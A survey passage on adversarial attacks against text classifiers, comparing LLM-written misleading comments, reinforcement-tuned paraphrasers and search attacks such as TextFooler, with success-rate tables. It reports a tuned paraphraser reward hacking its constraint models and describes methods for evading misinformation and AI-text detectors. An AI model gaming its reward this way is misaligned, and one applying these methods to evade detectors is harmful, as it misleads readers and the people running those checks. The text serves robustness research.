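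Recent attacks prompt a large language model to write fluent comments instead of training a generator. They differ in how much information about the target detector they give the model. In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input word contributes to a detector's decision, to find the words that push it towards "fake" or "real". They then ask a language model to write a believable comment containing those words. They report higher success rates than earlier comment attacks, including MALCOM, against dEFEND, RoBERTa and a small convolutional network, with comments that remained natural and relevant.

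The language model provides the style and relevance that MALCOM got from a discriminator and a topic loss, and the word list replaces the attack loss. The reported advantage is somewhat surprising, because the list contains much less information about the detector than a gradient does. The advantage suggests that these detectors rely heavily on particular words, as the entailment models did on "nobody".

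*CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model no information about the detector under attack. The prompt asks for the article's key points and then for a misleading comment that distorts facts, confuses the logic or manipulates emotions. Three open models wrote the comments, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses fake stories or raises false alarms. Weibo16 is a Chinese dataset and RumourEval-19 an English one.

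| Detector | Weibo16: before | After | RumourEval-19: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.407 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.662 | 0.456 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 | 0.366 | 0.628 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, a language model | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.553 | 0.343 |

Every detector performed worse, and on Weibo16 the language model's performance dropped the most. It was the best of the four language models tested as detectors on that dataset, so a capable model does not necessarily resist misleading comments. The English results are rough estimates because the test set contains only 55 stories.

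Tong and colleagues also measured the success rate of attacks on their own detector before training it to resist them. The rate rose from 14.5% with no malicious comments to 28.7% with three. Since the rate was 14.5% even without malicious comments, some of the measured success, as with MALCOM, was not caused by the attack. Emotional comments worked best, with an average success rate of 28.3%, compared with 24.1% for confused logic and 20.6% for distorted facts.

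These rates are far below MALCOM's 98.1%, but the two experiments were very different. MALCOM was trained against the detector it attacked, aimed for a single label and targeted articles that had no comments. Tong and colleagues did not run MALCOM on their data, so their results do not show whether a prompted language model works better than a trained generator. Their attack is neither learned nor a search by the definitions used here, because it uses no feedback from the detector. A natural next step would be to train a large language model on the detector's loss, much as Zogaj and colleagues did with translation quality.

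Attackers can also fake more than comments. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), groups comment attacks with attacks on sharing patterns and with long campaigns by networks of automated accounts. Some of these campaigns use reinforcement learning to train the accounts when to interact so that they gain influence without being caught. Such attacks are learned too, but the training produces a way of behaving over weeks rather than a piece of text.

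## How does a paraphrase network become an attacker?

A paraphrase network rewrites the input itself, unlike MALCOM, which adds a comment and leaves the article unchanged. Its output is therefore an adversarial example only if the new wording keeps the meaning. Le, Park and Lee list such a network among the learned attacks, but a network trained on ordinary paraphrase pairs learns nothing about the victim model's mistakes. To exploit those mistakes, an attacker can test many paraphrases on the victim or reward the network during training whenever the victim errs.

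### A network that rewords questions

*Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019) tests whether question-answering systems can handle reworded questions. It uses SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

The paraphrase network is a transformer that takes a question and a suggested word or phrase, then writes a new question around the suggestion. Different suggestions lead to different paraphrases of the same question. The network can also copy words from the original, which helps with names.

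Each training example consists of a question, a suggestion and a target question with the same meaning. Gan and Ng took the suggestion from the target, choosing something that the original question lacked. For example, if the original is "what nutrients do green peppers have in them?" and the target is "what nutrients does a green pepper contain?", the suggestion can be "contain". About 350,000 pairs came from WikiAnswers, a noisy collection with many versions of each question. Another 280,000 came from Quora, a question-and-answer site, where the two questions in a pair are usually closer in meaning.

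For a new question, Gan and Ng look up suggestions in a database of phrases with similar meanings. Many of these don't fit, so a separate model scores how close each resulting paraphrase is to the original question. They discard any paraphrase that scores 0.95 or lower. None of these steps uses a question-answering system.

Human raters judged that only 78.1% of a sample of 3,000 paraphrases that passed this strict filter had the same meaning as the original. Gan and Ng then kept only paraphrases that both raters accepted, at most one per original question, which left 1,062. They also prepared a separate set of 56 harder questions. The table gives F1, which in question answering measures how well the words of the system's answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

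| System | 1,062 questions: original | Paraphrased | 56 questions: original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

The network generated the 1,062 paraphrases, but Gan and Ng wrote the 56 rewritten questions by hand. They searched the dataset for paragraphs with a plausible wrong answer, then reworded the question using words that appeared near that answer. One original question asks what year *Doctor Who* began airing in HDTV, and the correct answer is 2009. The paragraph also says that episodes "have been televised since 1963". When the question became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the system answered 1963.

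BERT's 26-point drop therefore shows what a person can do when they know that these systems match words between question and paragraph. The network alone caused the drop of about 3 points. BERT's exact answers fell from 888 out of 1,062 to 848, a net loss of 40, since some paraphrases may have turned wrong answers into right ones. This loss is a useful warning about how fragile the system is, but it would be a very weak attack, and Gan and Ng call this set non-adversarial.

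### A network that changes the grammar

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) presents a syntactically controlled paraphrase network, or SCPN. The network takes a sentence and a description of the grammar that the paraphrase should have, rather than a word that it should include.

Training the network required millions of paraphrases with known grammatical structure, which no public dataset offered, so the paraphrases came from back-translation. A translation system took a collection of English and Czech sentence pairs and translated the Czech half into English. Each translation usually had the same meaning as the original English sentence but different wording. This gave over 50 million pairs of English sentences. A parser then worked out the grammatical structure, or parse, of each sentence. During training,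 the network receives one sentence and the parse of its partner, and learns to write the partner.

A full parse can contain hundreds of symbols, too many for a user to write out for each sentence. Iyyer and colleagues therefore let the user give a parse template, which contains only the top two levels. The template for "She drove home." is little more than a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. But when they gave templates directly to the paraphraser, its output lost the meaning of the input and was often short and formulaic. So they used two networks. The first expands the template into a full parse, using the parse of the input as a guide, and the second generates a sentence to fit that parse.

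Not every sentence fits every template. With one template, SCPN turned "with the help of captain picard, the borg will be prepared for everything" into "now, the borg will be prepared by picard, will it?" A filter removes outputs that share too few words with the original or have too low a similarity score.

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two recurrent networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that judged textual entailment on SICK, a dataset of short, simple sentences. For each input, SCPN wrote paraphrases for ten templates drawn at random from the twenty most common. For comparison, the researchers also used the ten most probable outputs of plain back-translation from English to Czech and back. They counted an input as broken if the network classified it correctly but misclassified at least one of its paraphrases. To check validity, they showed people 100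 successful paraphrases from each method and counted how many kept the original label.

| Task | Method | Inputs broken | Paraphrases valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Film reviews | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Entailment | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Entailment | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Some successful changes were tiny. The film-review classifier correctly labelled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but mislabelled "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

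SCPN broke roughly twice as many inputs as back-translation, although neither method had any information about the victim during training. An input counted as broken if any of its ten paraphrases fooled the victim, which helps to explain how SCPN succeeded without that information. An attacker would have to send the paraphrases to the victim to find out which ones worked, and that is a small search. If each paraphrase had an independent 5.3% chance of fooling the victim, ten paraphrases would be enough to break 41.8% of inputs, the share that SCPN broke. Paraphrases of the same sentence probably tend to succeed or fail together, so SCPN's real rate per paraphrase is likely higher than 5.3%, but it could still be far below 41.8%.

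Variety also matters in a search with ten tries. Back-translation tends to keep the input's grammar and swap a few words, so its ten outputs are often near-copies of one another, whereas SCPN's ten templates force ten different structures. SCPN's lead may come largely from giving the attacker more varied candidates to test. As a next step, Iyyer and colleagues suggested letting feedback from the victim model guide the choice of template.

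### Rewarding the paraphraser when the victim errs

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) started with an openly available T5 transformer that others had already trained to paraphrase, then used feedback from the victim classifier to change the paraphraser itself. An early version of the method appeared in a workshop paper, *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022).

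Researchers had trained attack generators before, and Roth and colleagues mention two examples. In 2019, Vijayaraghavan and Roy used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network that alters texts. Wong's 2017 attacker often produced repetitive output, drifted from the original meaning and earned reward without doing the task. Because Roth and colleagues started from a competent paraphraser, they could focus the training on fooling the victim model, though they did not avoid Wong's problems entirely.

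MALCOM's training passes a gradient from the detector back to the generator, which requires blending words together. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished text. Let $\pi_\theta(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that a paraphraser with parameters $\theta$ rewrites $x$ as $x'$, and let $r(x, x')$ be the reward for doing so. The average reward is a sum over all possible outputs, and its gradient is:

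$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{x'} \pi_\theta(x' \mid x)\, r(x, x') = \sum_{x'} \pi_\theta(x' \mid x)\, r(x, x')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x' \mid x)$$

The two sides are equal because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The right-hand side is an average over the paraphraser's outputs, so the policy-gradient method can estimate it from a random sample of them. The victim affects this estimate only through the number $r$, so the attacker never needs the victim's gradients.

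The raw estimate is noisy, so Roth and colleagues adjust the reward before using it. For each text, they draw one paraphrase and minimise this loss:

$$L = -\big(r(x, x') - b(x) - \beta D\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(x' \mid x)$$

The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward the paraphraser has recently received on the same text. Subtracting it means a paraphrase counts as a success only if it does better than usual. The last term, $D$, measures how far the tuned paraphraser's probabilities have moved from the original's, and it keeps the network from losing its ability to write English. A positive bracket makes the paraphrase more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

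The reward itself depends on $f_y$, the victim's probability for the correct label:

$$r(x, x') = \max\Big(0,\; \min\big(10,\; 35\, \delta(x, x')\, [f_y(x) - f_y(x')]\big)\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every constraint and 0 if it fails any. Suppose a paraphrase passes and lowers the victim's probability from 0.90 to 0.70, for a reward of 7. If the baseline is 4 and the penalty $\beta D$ is 1 (all invented numbers), the bracket equals 2 and the paraphrase becomes more likely. With the same baseline and penalty, a paraphrase that fails one constraint gets a reward of 0, however far it lowers the victim's probability, and the bracket equals −5.

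The reward reaches its cap of 10 once the victim model's probability for the correct label has fallen by about 29 percentage points. A paraphrase that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.66 therefore earns the full reward, even though the victim still picks the correct one of two labels. The reward encourages paraphrases that lower the victim's confidence, but not necessarily by enough to cause an error.

### How the paraphraser cheated

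Three of the constraints use other trained models. One model estimates whether the paraphrase contradicts the original, another measures similarity in meaning, and a third judges whether the sentence is acceptable English. The tuned paraphraser soon found outputs that scored well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. Roth and colleagues illustrate the tricks it tried on one film review: "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". During training, the paraphraser learned to:

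- cut the review to "safe conduct."
- reverse it, so that the film does "hit the entertainment bull's-eye"
- add a telephone number to the end, twice
- switch into French for a few words ("ambitieux et")
- write "fails to fail to hit"
- pad the ending with a string of "and"s
- put "although" at the front and "nonetheless" at the end

The contrast words work on reviews of either label because they soften whatever the review says. Roth and colleagues responded with two more constraints. The paraphrase must be within 30 characters of the original's length, and it may not begin or end with a linking phrase such as "however" unless the original does. They left the other tricks to the existing checks.

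Patching the reward this way can't fully solve the problem, because the constraints are themselves neural models. The paraphraser is rewarded for text that one classifier mislabels and three others accept, and the reward is the same whether they accept it correctly or by mistake. The workshop paper includes a successful attack on the financial news sentence "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million". One of the rewritten versions is "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.", which the constraint models accepted even though the second figure is cut short.

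Three of the researchers checked attacks on 41 financial sentences without knowing which method had produced each text. They judged that the tuned paraphraser had kept the original label only 59% of the time, so many of its outputs were invalid. The untuned paraphraser always kept the label but fooled the victim model on far fewer sentences.

Tuning also made the outputs more alike. Roth and colleagues noticed that the successful paraphrases of different texts often contained the same phrases, which they compared to universal triggers. The network had learned which phrases shift the predicted sentiment on many texts, and it inserted them where it could. Zogaj and colleagues' translation generator and MALCOM without its style module also drifted toward writing the same phrase for every input, although this paraphraser remained far from doing so.

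### How much did the tuning add?

The fairest comparison for a tuned paraphraser is the same paraphraser before tuning. Roth and colleagues generated 48 paraphrases of each text and counted the attack as a success if at least one passed all the constraints and fooled the victim. They tried four ways of generating the paraphrases. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, beam search looks for the most probable paraphrases, and the other two methods modify beam search to produce more varied results. The table gives the better of two training settings for each method.

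| Method of generation | Film reviews: before tuning | After | Financial news: before tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 30.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Beam search, some variety | 20.6% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| Beam search, more variety | 24.5% | 66.0% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

Tuning helped in every case. The effect is clearest for plain beam search, which went from worst to best on both datasets. Before tuning, the network's most probable paraphrases were ordinary ones that rarely confused the victim. Tuning raised the probability of paraphrases that did, so the attack no longer depended on chance during sampling.

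The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Each figure comes from the best of three training runs, chosen on separate validation data, and the runs varied a lot. The running text of the paper also gives lower rates for beam search, 61.9% on film reviews and 82.0% on financial news, without explaining the difference. Even those rates are several times what the untuned network achieved with beam search. (The tuned network also beat search attacks with similar query budgets, though not the most expensive one.)

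### A reward that adds instead of vetoing

In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) built a similar attacker, called TPRL, with a different reward. They first trained FLAN-T5, a variant of T5, to write paraphrases that substantially change a sentence's wording and word order. For training data, they started with 560,550 pairs of paraphrases and removed pairs that shared too many words, had too similar a word order, or differed too much in meaning, which left 96,073. They then tuned the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the network's choices.

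The reward is a plain average:

$$r(x, x') = 0.5\,\big(1 - f_y(x')\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MI}(x, x')$$

$\mathrm{MI}$ stands for mutual implication. A model estimates how likely it is that the original implies the paraphrase and how likely it is that the paraphrase implies the original, and $\mathrm{MI}$ is the average of the two. Kassem and Saad chose it because common similarity scores rate sentences with different meanings too highly. BERTScore, for example, rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar, but neither implies the other.

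The two rewards treat imperfect outputs very differently. Take a review to which the victim gives the correct label with probability 0.9, and three invented outputs:

| Output | Victim's probability for the correct label | MI | Reward in Kassem and Saad | Reward in Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the review | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Faithful paraphrase that fools the victim | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 10 |
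| Unrelated sentence that fools the victim | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 |

Both rewards are highest for the faithful paraphrase. But the average also gives substantial credit to an exact copy and to an unrelated sentence, so a network that can't find good attacks may learn to produce either of those instead. The veto gives no credit to either, which leaves such a network with very little to learn from. Kassem and Saad saw learning fail against a BERT classifier of hate speech, where their generator never found an effective policy and kept earning low rewards.

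The tuning worked in most cases. Across five victim models, average accuracy was between 35% and 42% on the tuned network's paraphrases, compared with between 63% and 90% on the untuned network's. These averages may cover different datasets, because on some datasets the untuned network's outputs failed the filter for mutual implication. A rival attack that rewrote text in another style, without any reward for fooling the victim, lowered accuracy further, to between 28% and 37%, but its rewrites preserved the original meaning less well.

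People read 100 adversarial film reviews, 31 to 36 from each of three methods, and judged whether each review still had its original sentiment. They judged that it did for 72% of the reviews from the tuned paraphraser, 51.5% from SCPN and 32.2% from style transfer. Most of the style-transfer reviews were not valid adversarial examples, and the victim model may often have been right about the new text. With so few reviews per method, the gap between the tuned paraphraser and SCPN could be due to chance. SCPN's score is well below the 77.1% that Iyyer and colleagues found on film reviews. Such rates depend heavily on the raters and the selection of examples.

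Kassem and Saad built the attacker mainly to improve classifiers by retraining them on its output. Gan and Ng built theirs for the same reason, as did Iyyer and colleagues.

### Large language models that reword to order

Current language models can paraphrase well without special training, so attackers can now either tune one or simply give it instructions. *StealthRL* (2026) tunes Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to reword machine-written text so that AI-text detectors no longer flag it. The tuning uses GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Zogaj and colleagues used against translators.

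Most other recent attackers don't train the language model. They use the victim's feedback to change the prompt or to choose among the model's outputs. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) attacks classifiers that are themselves large language models, such as GPT-4o prompted to detect spam. Its more elaborate attack uses several prompted models. One explains why the victim chose its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the victim still classifies the text correctly or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds.

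This attack's success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 47.4% on one of two spam datasets to 96.8% on hate speech. PromptAttack, an earlier method that asks a language model for generic changes such as typos, synonyms or paraphrases, never succeeded on more than 1.2% of texts. The methods differ in more than their use of feedback, but the result suggests that generic rewording alone rarely fools a strong modern classifier.

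A simpler version, in which one model rewrites the text and is told only whether it succeeded, did even better than the elaborate one against Llama-3-70B on spam. But Sultana and colleagues found that many of its outputs were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. The similarity checker, also Llama-3-70B, still gave these outputs high scores. This attacker was not trained with a reward, but repeated selection against a flawed check led it to exploit the flaws, much as the tuned paraphraser of Roth and colleagues did when it cut a review to two words.

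Feedback also doesn't guarantee that a language model will adapt to the victim. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested this against a classifier that labels personal stories as true or invented. Llama 3.3, the attacker, had up to ten attempts at each story and received the classifier's label and confidence after each one. Human volunteers did the same task with the same instructions.

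| Attacker | Invented stories made to look true | True stories made to look invented |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Human volunteers | 52.7% | 52.2% |

The language model was excellent in one direction and almost useless in the other. An exploratory analysis of the texts suggests why. People used cues that they associated with lying or truth-telling, whereas the model made generic changes that the classifier takes as signs of truth. If that is right, the model's success on invented stories came mostly from a match between its writing habits and the classifier's bias. An attacker who tested only that direction would have credited the model with a skill it didn't have. (The human rates leave out the 70 rewrites that strayed furthest from the original story, while the researchers excluded no model rewrites for that reason.)

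Other attackers use the victim's feedback to choose among wordings that a language model proposes. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), a detector of machine-written text helps select candidate text as the model writes. This method evades detectors better than simple paraphrasing does. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) attacks systems that check claims against evidence. It needs only yes-or-no feedback, which one prompted model uses to improve the instructions for another.

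Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, split a language model's paraphrase into separate changes. In one example, the model rewrites "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The three changes are "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". The attack then uses a beam search to find a combination of changes that fools the victim within 50 queries.

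Splitting complete rewordings into small changes and trying combinations of them lowered the success rate against a BERT model that checks claims from 64.4% to 44.4% of texts, but raised the average similarity to the original from 0.73 to 0.82. The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which were often too different from the original to be useful in the attack.

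Przybyła and colleagues contrast their search with XARELLO, an attacker that uses reinforcement learning to learn which changes work over many attacks on one victim. XARELLO then needs far fewer queries for later texts, but it may not be practical if the victim's owner updates the model often.

### Which of these attackers are learned?

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned generator with a search for each input. It uses policy gradients to train a BERT model to propose substitute words that lower the victim's confidence, updating only about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters. At test time, it searches each new text much as TextFooler does, but with substitutes fitted to the victim instead of synonyms. On textual entailment, it reduced the victim's accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries.

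The table classifies each attacker by the same three questions as the universal trigger earlier.

| Attacker | Trained part writes the finished text | Victim used in training | Selection against the victim at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Ng's network | yes | no | none |
| SCPN | yes | no | up to 10 paraphrases |
| Tuned T5 of Roth and colleagues | yes | yes | 48 paraphrases |
| TPRL | yes | yes | none |
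| *RL-ATTACK* | no, it proposes words | yes | greedy search over words |
| Prompted models of Sultana and colleagues | yes | no | up to 8 rounds |
| Split rewordings of Przybyła and colleagues | no, it proposes changes | no | beam search, up to 50 queries |

The answer to both questions about training is yes only for the two reward-tuned paraphrasers. Gan and Ng's network was trained only to paraphrase, so it doesn't fit Le, Park and Lee's own description of learned attacks. SCPN and the prompted language models become attackers only through tests run on each input, so these methods are searches with very good candidates.

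The tuned T5 is a learned attack, but it still searches by trying 48 paraphrases of each input. One experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the tuning and the search each contribute. Roth and colleagues attacked a BERT model that sorts questions by the type of answer they expect. The untuned paraphraser succeeded on 42.2% of questions, but on average only 1.9 of its 48 paraphrases worked, or about 4%. After tuning, it succeeded on 95.8% of questions, and an average of 26.6 of the 48 worked, or about 55%. Tuning therefore roughly doubled the success rate per question and multiplied the success rate per paraphrase by 14. An attacker with the untuned network depends almost entirely on testing paraphrases to find one that works, while an attacker with the tuned network could send a single untested paraphrase and expect to succeed about half the time.

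## Which family succeeds more often under equal conditions?

Neither family succeeds more often in every experiment. Roth and colleagues' trained paraphraser, using about 50 queries per text, beat the search attacks they ran against the same victim models, but a search that used about 1,000 queries did even better. In a larger comparison, ordinary synonym searches beat both a paraphraser and a universal trigger. The attacks in these experiments rarely worked under the same rules, and human readers of the altered texts often disagreed that the victim model had made a mistake.

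### Two words for every attack

The experiment behind the 2020 claim allowed every attack two words per review. Le and colleagues ran three search attacks and a universal trigger against a small convolutional network on two film-review datasets, MR and SST. The table gives the share of reviews that the network still classified correctly, for each label the attack targeted. In the last row, a triggered review counts as an attack only if it passes the same similarity check as TextFooler and TextBugger.

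| Attack | MR, towards negative | MR, towards positive | SST, towards negative | SST, towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 91.9% | 48.8% | 90.1% | 60.3% |
| TextBugger | 91.9% | 46.7% | 87.9% | 63.8% |
| TextFooler | 70.4% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 34.3% |
| Universal trigger | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Universal trigger, after the check | 29.2% | 28.3% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the trigger is well ahead even after the check. This is true when the goal is a negative label, where the trigger leads TextFooler by more than 35 percentage points on both collections. When the goal is a positive label, it leads by six points on SST and trails by two on MR. The search attacks appear much stronger when the goal is a positive label, but the table omits the network's accuracy without an attack, so some of their apparent successes may be inputs the network already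 misclassified.

A two-word limit seriously handicaps TextFooler, which normally keeps replacing words until the label changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran it without that limit against a BERT model on MR. It succeeded on 91.1% of reviews and changed 18.9% of the words on average, or nearly four words in a 20-word review. Many of those successes would be impossible with only two changes. Under the two-word limit, the convolutional network still classified about 48% of MR reviews correctly, although it should be easier to fool than BERT.

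The limit also counts two very different changes as equal. TextFooler must spend its two words on near-synonyms of words already in the review, which leaves at most the 428,000 options counted earlier, and far fewer after its checks. A trigger can add any two words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 offers 100 million pairs. (The search attacks that lost to MALCOM worked under a similar handicap, with one changed word against a whole comment.)

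The similarity check, however, puts the trigger at a disadvantage. TextFooler runs the check during its search, so it can try another substitute when one fails. Le and colleagues applied the check to the trigger only afterwards and made no second attempt when a review failed. An attacker who accounted for the check when fitting the phrase, or kept a few backup phrases, might well push accuracy below 28%.

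### A trained paraphraser against nine searches

Roth and colleagues tested the two families under rules that were much closer to equal. They compared their tuned paraphraser with nine search attacks on short film reviews and financial news sentences, using small models related to BERT as victims. Every attack had to satisfy the five constraints built into the paraphraser's reward. The search attacks also could not change a word twice or alter function words such as "the".

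The search attacks differed in where their substitutes came from and how widely they searched. BAE, like BERT-Attack, takes substitutes from a language model. The table gives the average number of queries per text, excluding the paraphraser's training queries.

| Attack | Film reviews: success | Queries | Financial news: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model substitutes, beam of 2 | 39.6% | 42 | 39.0% | 58 |
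| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| Language-model substitutes, beam of 5 | 69.4% | 282 | 69.2% | 290 |
| Embedding substitutes, beam of 5 | 79.4% | 327 | 64.8% | 498 |
| Language-model substitutes, genetic | 69.1% | 425 | 69.2% | 463 |
| Embedding substitutes, genetic | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
| Language-model substitutes, beam of 10 | 77.2% | 790 | 75.5% | 697 |
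| Language-model changes with added and deleted words, beam of 5 | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Tuned paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

With a similar number of queries, the paraphraser was 18 points ahead of the best search on film reviews and 28 points ahead on financial news. Only the search that used the most queries beat it on both. The test sets were small, with 359 reviews and 159 news sentences, so that search's lead on financial news was just five sentences.

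The searches gained more from being allowed other kinds of edits than from making more queries. Two of them used the same beam of 5 and the same number of candidates per word, but one could only replace words, while the other could also add and delete them. Allowing additions and deletions raised success from 69.4% to 93.9% on film reviews and from 69.2% to 91.2% on financial news. Doubling both the beam and the number of candidates, while still allowing only replacements, added about eight points on film reviews and six on financial news. The paraphraser can rewrite a whole sentence, so part of its lead over the searches that only replace words may also come from its wider range of edits, and the rest from training.

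The result on film reviews is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper's text gives lower success rates for the paraphraser, 61.9% on film reviews and 82.0% on financial news. At these rates, the paraphraser would still beat eight of the nine searches on financial news, but on film reviews it would lose to eight of the nine, including TextFooler, which used almost the same number of queries.

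The lower figures cannot come from a single run on these test sets, because no whole number of successes out of 359 or 159 gives 61.9% or 82.0%. They may be averages over several training runs, whereas the figures in the table come from the run that did best on separate validation data. If so, 61.9% is the better estimate of what an attacker who trains only once can expect.

The earlier test on questions does average over three runs. Against a BERT model, the paraphraser succeeded on 95.8% of questions, compared with 91.2% for the most computationally intensive search and 88.5% for BAE. Against a smaller version of BERT, the figures were 97.9%, 94.1% and 89.3%. Both models were so easy to attack that the differences between attacks are small, but the paraphraser had the highest success rate against each.

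### Fifteen attacks on one victim

*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that includes attacks from both families, and tests 15 of them against one BERT model. The test used 1,000 sentences that the model had classified correctly, taken from SST-2, a two-label version of the SST film reviews. Each attack could make at most 500 queries per sentence and otherwise used its default settings, because the attacks were too varied to share many constraints. The similarity column gives the average score from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses for its similarity check.

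| Attack | What it does | Success | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | searches over similar words | 90% | 0.87 | 130.5 |
| BERT-Attack | searches over a language model's substitutes | 87% | 0.86 | 51.9 |
| Particle swarm | searches over related words | 82% | 0.89 | 177.9 |
| SCPN | paraphrases the sentence | 68% | 0.56 | 11.0 |
| DeepWordBug | searches over misspellings | 46% | 0.73 | 22.0 |
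| Universal trigger | adds a fixed phrase | 43% | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| Genetic attack | searches over similar words | 36% | 0.88 | 242.1 |
| VIPER | swaps in lookalike characters | 27% | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| SEA | applies fixed paraphrasing rules | 12% | 0.90 | 2.0 |

Two of these attacks, the trigger and SEA (which learns a set of rewording rules), are fitted once and then reused on every sentence. Both succeeded far less often than TextFooler. SCPN did better, helped by selecting among about ten paraphrases of each sentence.

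The trigger's 43% success rate is far below the near-total success that Le and colleagues report. One possible reason is that BERT resists triggers better than a small convolutional network does. Another is that a trigger aimed at one label cannot change the victim model's prediction on a sentence that already gets that label. Zeng and colleagues do not say how many triggers they fitted, but if they fitted only one, its success rate on a balanced set of sentences could not have been much above 50%.

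SCPN's 68% success rate is probably too high, because Zeng and colleagues did not apply the filter that Iyyer and colleagues had used to discard poor paraphrases. The paraphrases' average similarity of 0.56 suggests that many would have failed it. But the similarity score is too lenient on the trigger, which puts a meaningless phrase in front of a sentence. The resulting sentences scored 0.85 on average, almost as high as sentences with a few words swapped for synonyms.

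*Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites *OpenAttack* for the claim that character-level and word-level attacks succeed more often than sentence-level attacks. The claim about words is largely right, since five word-level searches beat SCPN in this table, though the genetic attack did not. The claim about characters is wrong for SCPN, which beat both character-only attacks by more than 20 points.

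Even TextFooler's lead over SCPN may be due to settings. When Zhang and colleagues ran TextFooler against a BERT model on SST-2, it succeeded on 68.0% of sentences, the same rate as SCPN in *OpenAttack*. TextFooler's two results on this dataset therefore differ by as much as TextFooler and SCPN do in *OpenAttack*. TextFooler used 52 queries per sentence in Zhang and colleagues' run, compared with 130 in *OpenAttack*, so it may have stopped earlier or faced stricter checks.

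### Was the victim model really wrong?

Success rates count every changed label as a mistake, but sometimes the new label is right for the altered text. In one of TextFooler's reported successes, a positive film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier called the altered review negative. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, BERT-Attack changed "rivals the top japanese animations of recent vintage" to "rivals the bottom japanese animations".

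A similar case occurred in the experiments of Roth and colleagues, where the victim was a question classifier. Two search attacks changed a question beginning "How can I get some free technical information" into one beginning "When can I get", and the victim classified the new question as asking for a number. That label was correct, because the dataset counts dates as numbers. The paraphraser also produced a doubtful example. It changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", which no longer clearly asks for a place, although the victim's label, "abbreviation", was wrong for both versions.

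Papers that introduce an attack often test their altered texts on very few people. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, report that TextFooler's own evaluation used two raters, BERT-Attack's used three and several others used none. They recruited 378 people to judge nine word-level search attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. For the main questions, each person saw five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it.

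| Text | Given the original label | Suspected of being altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
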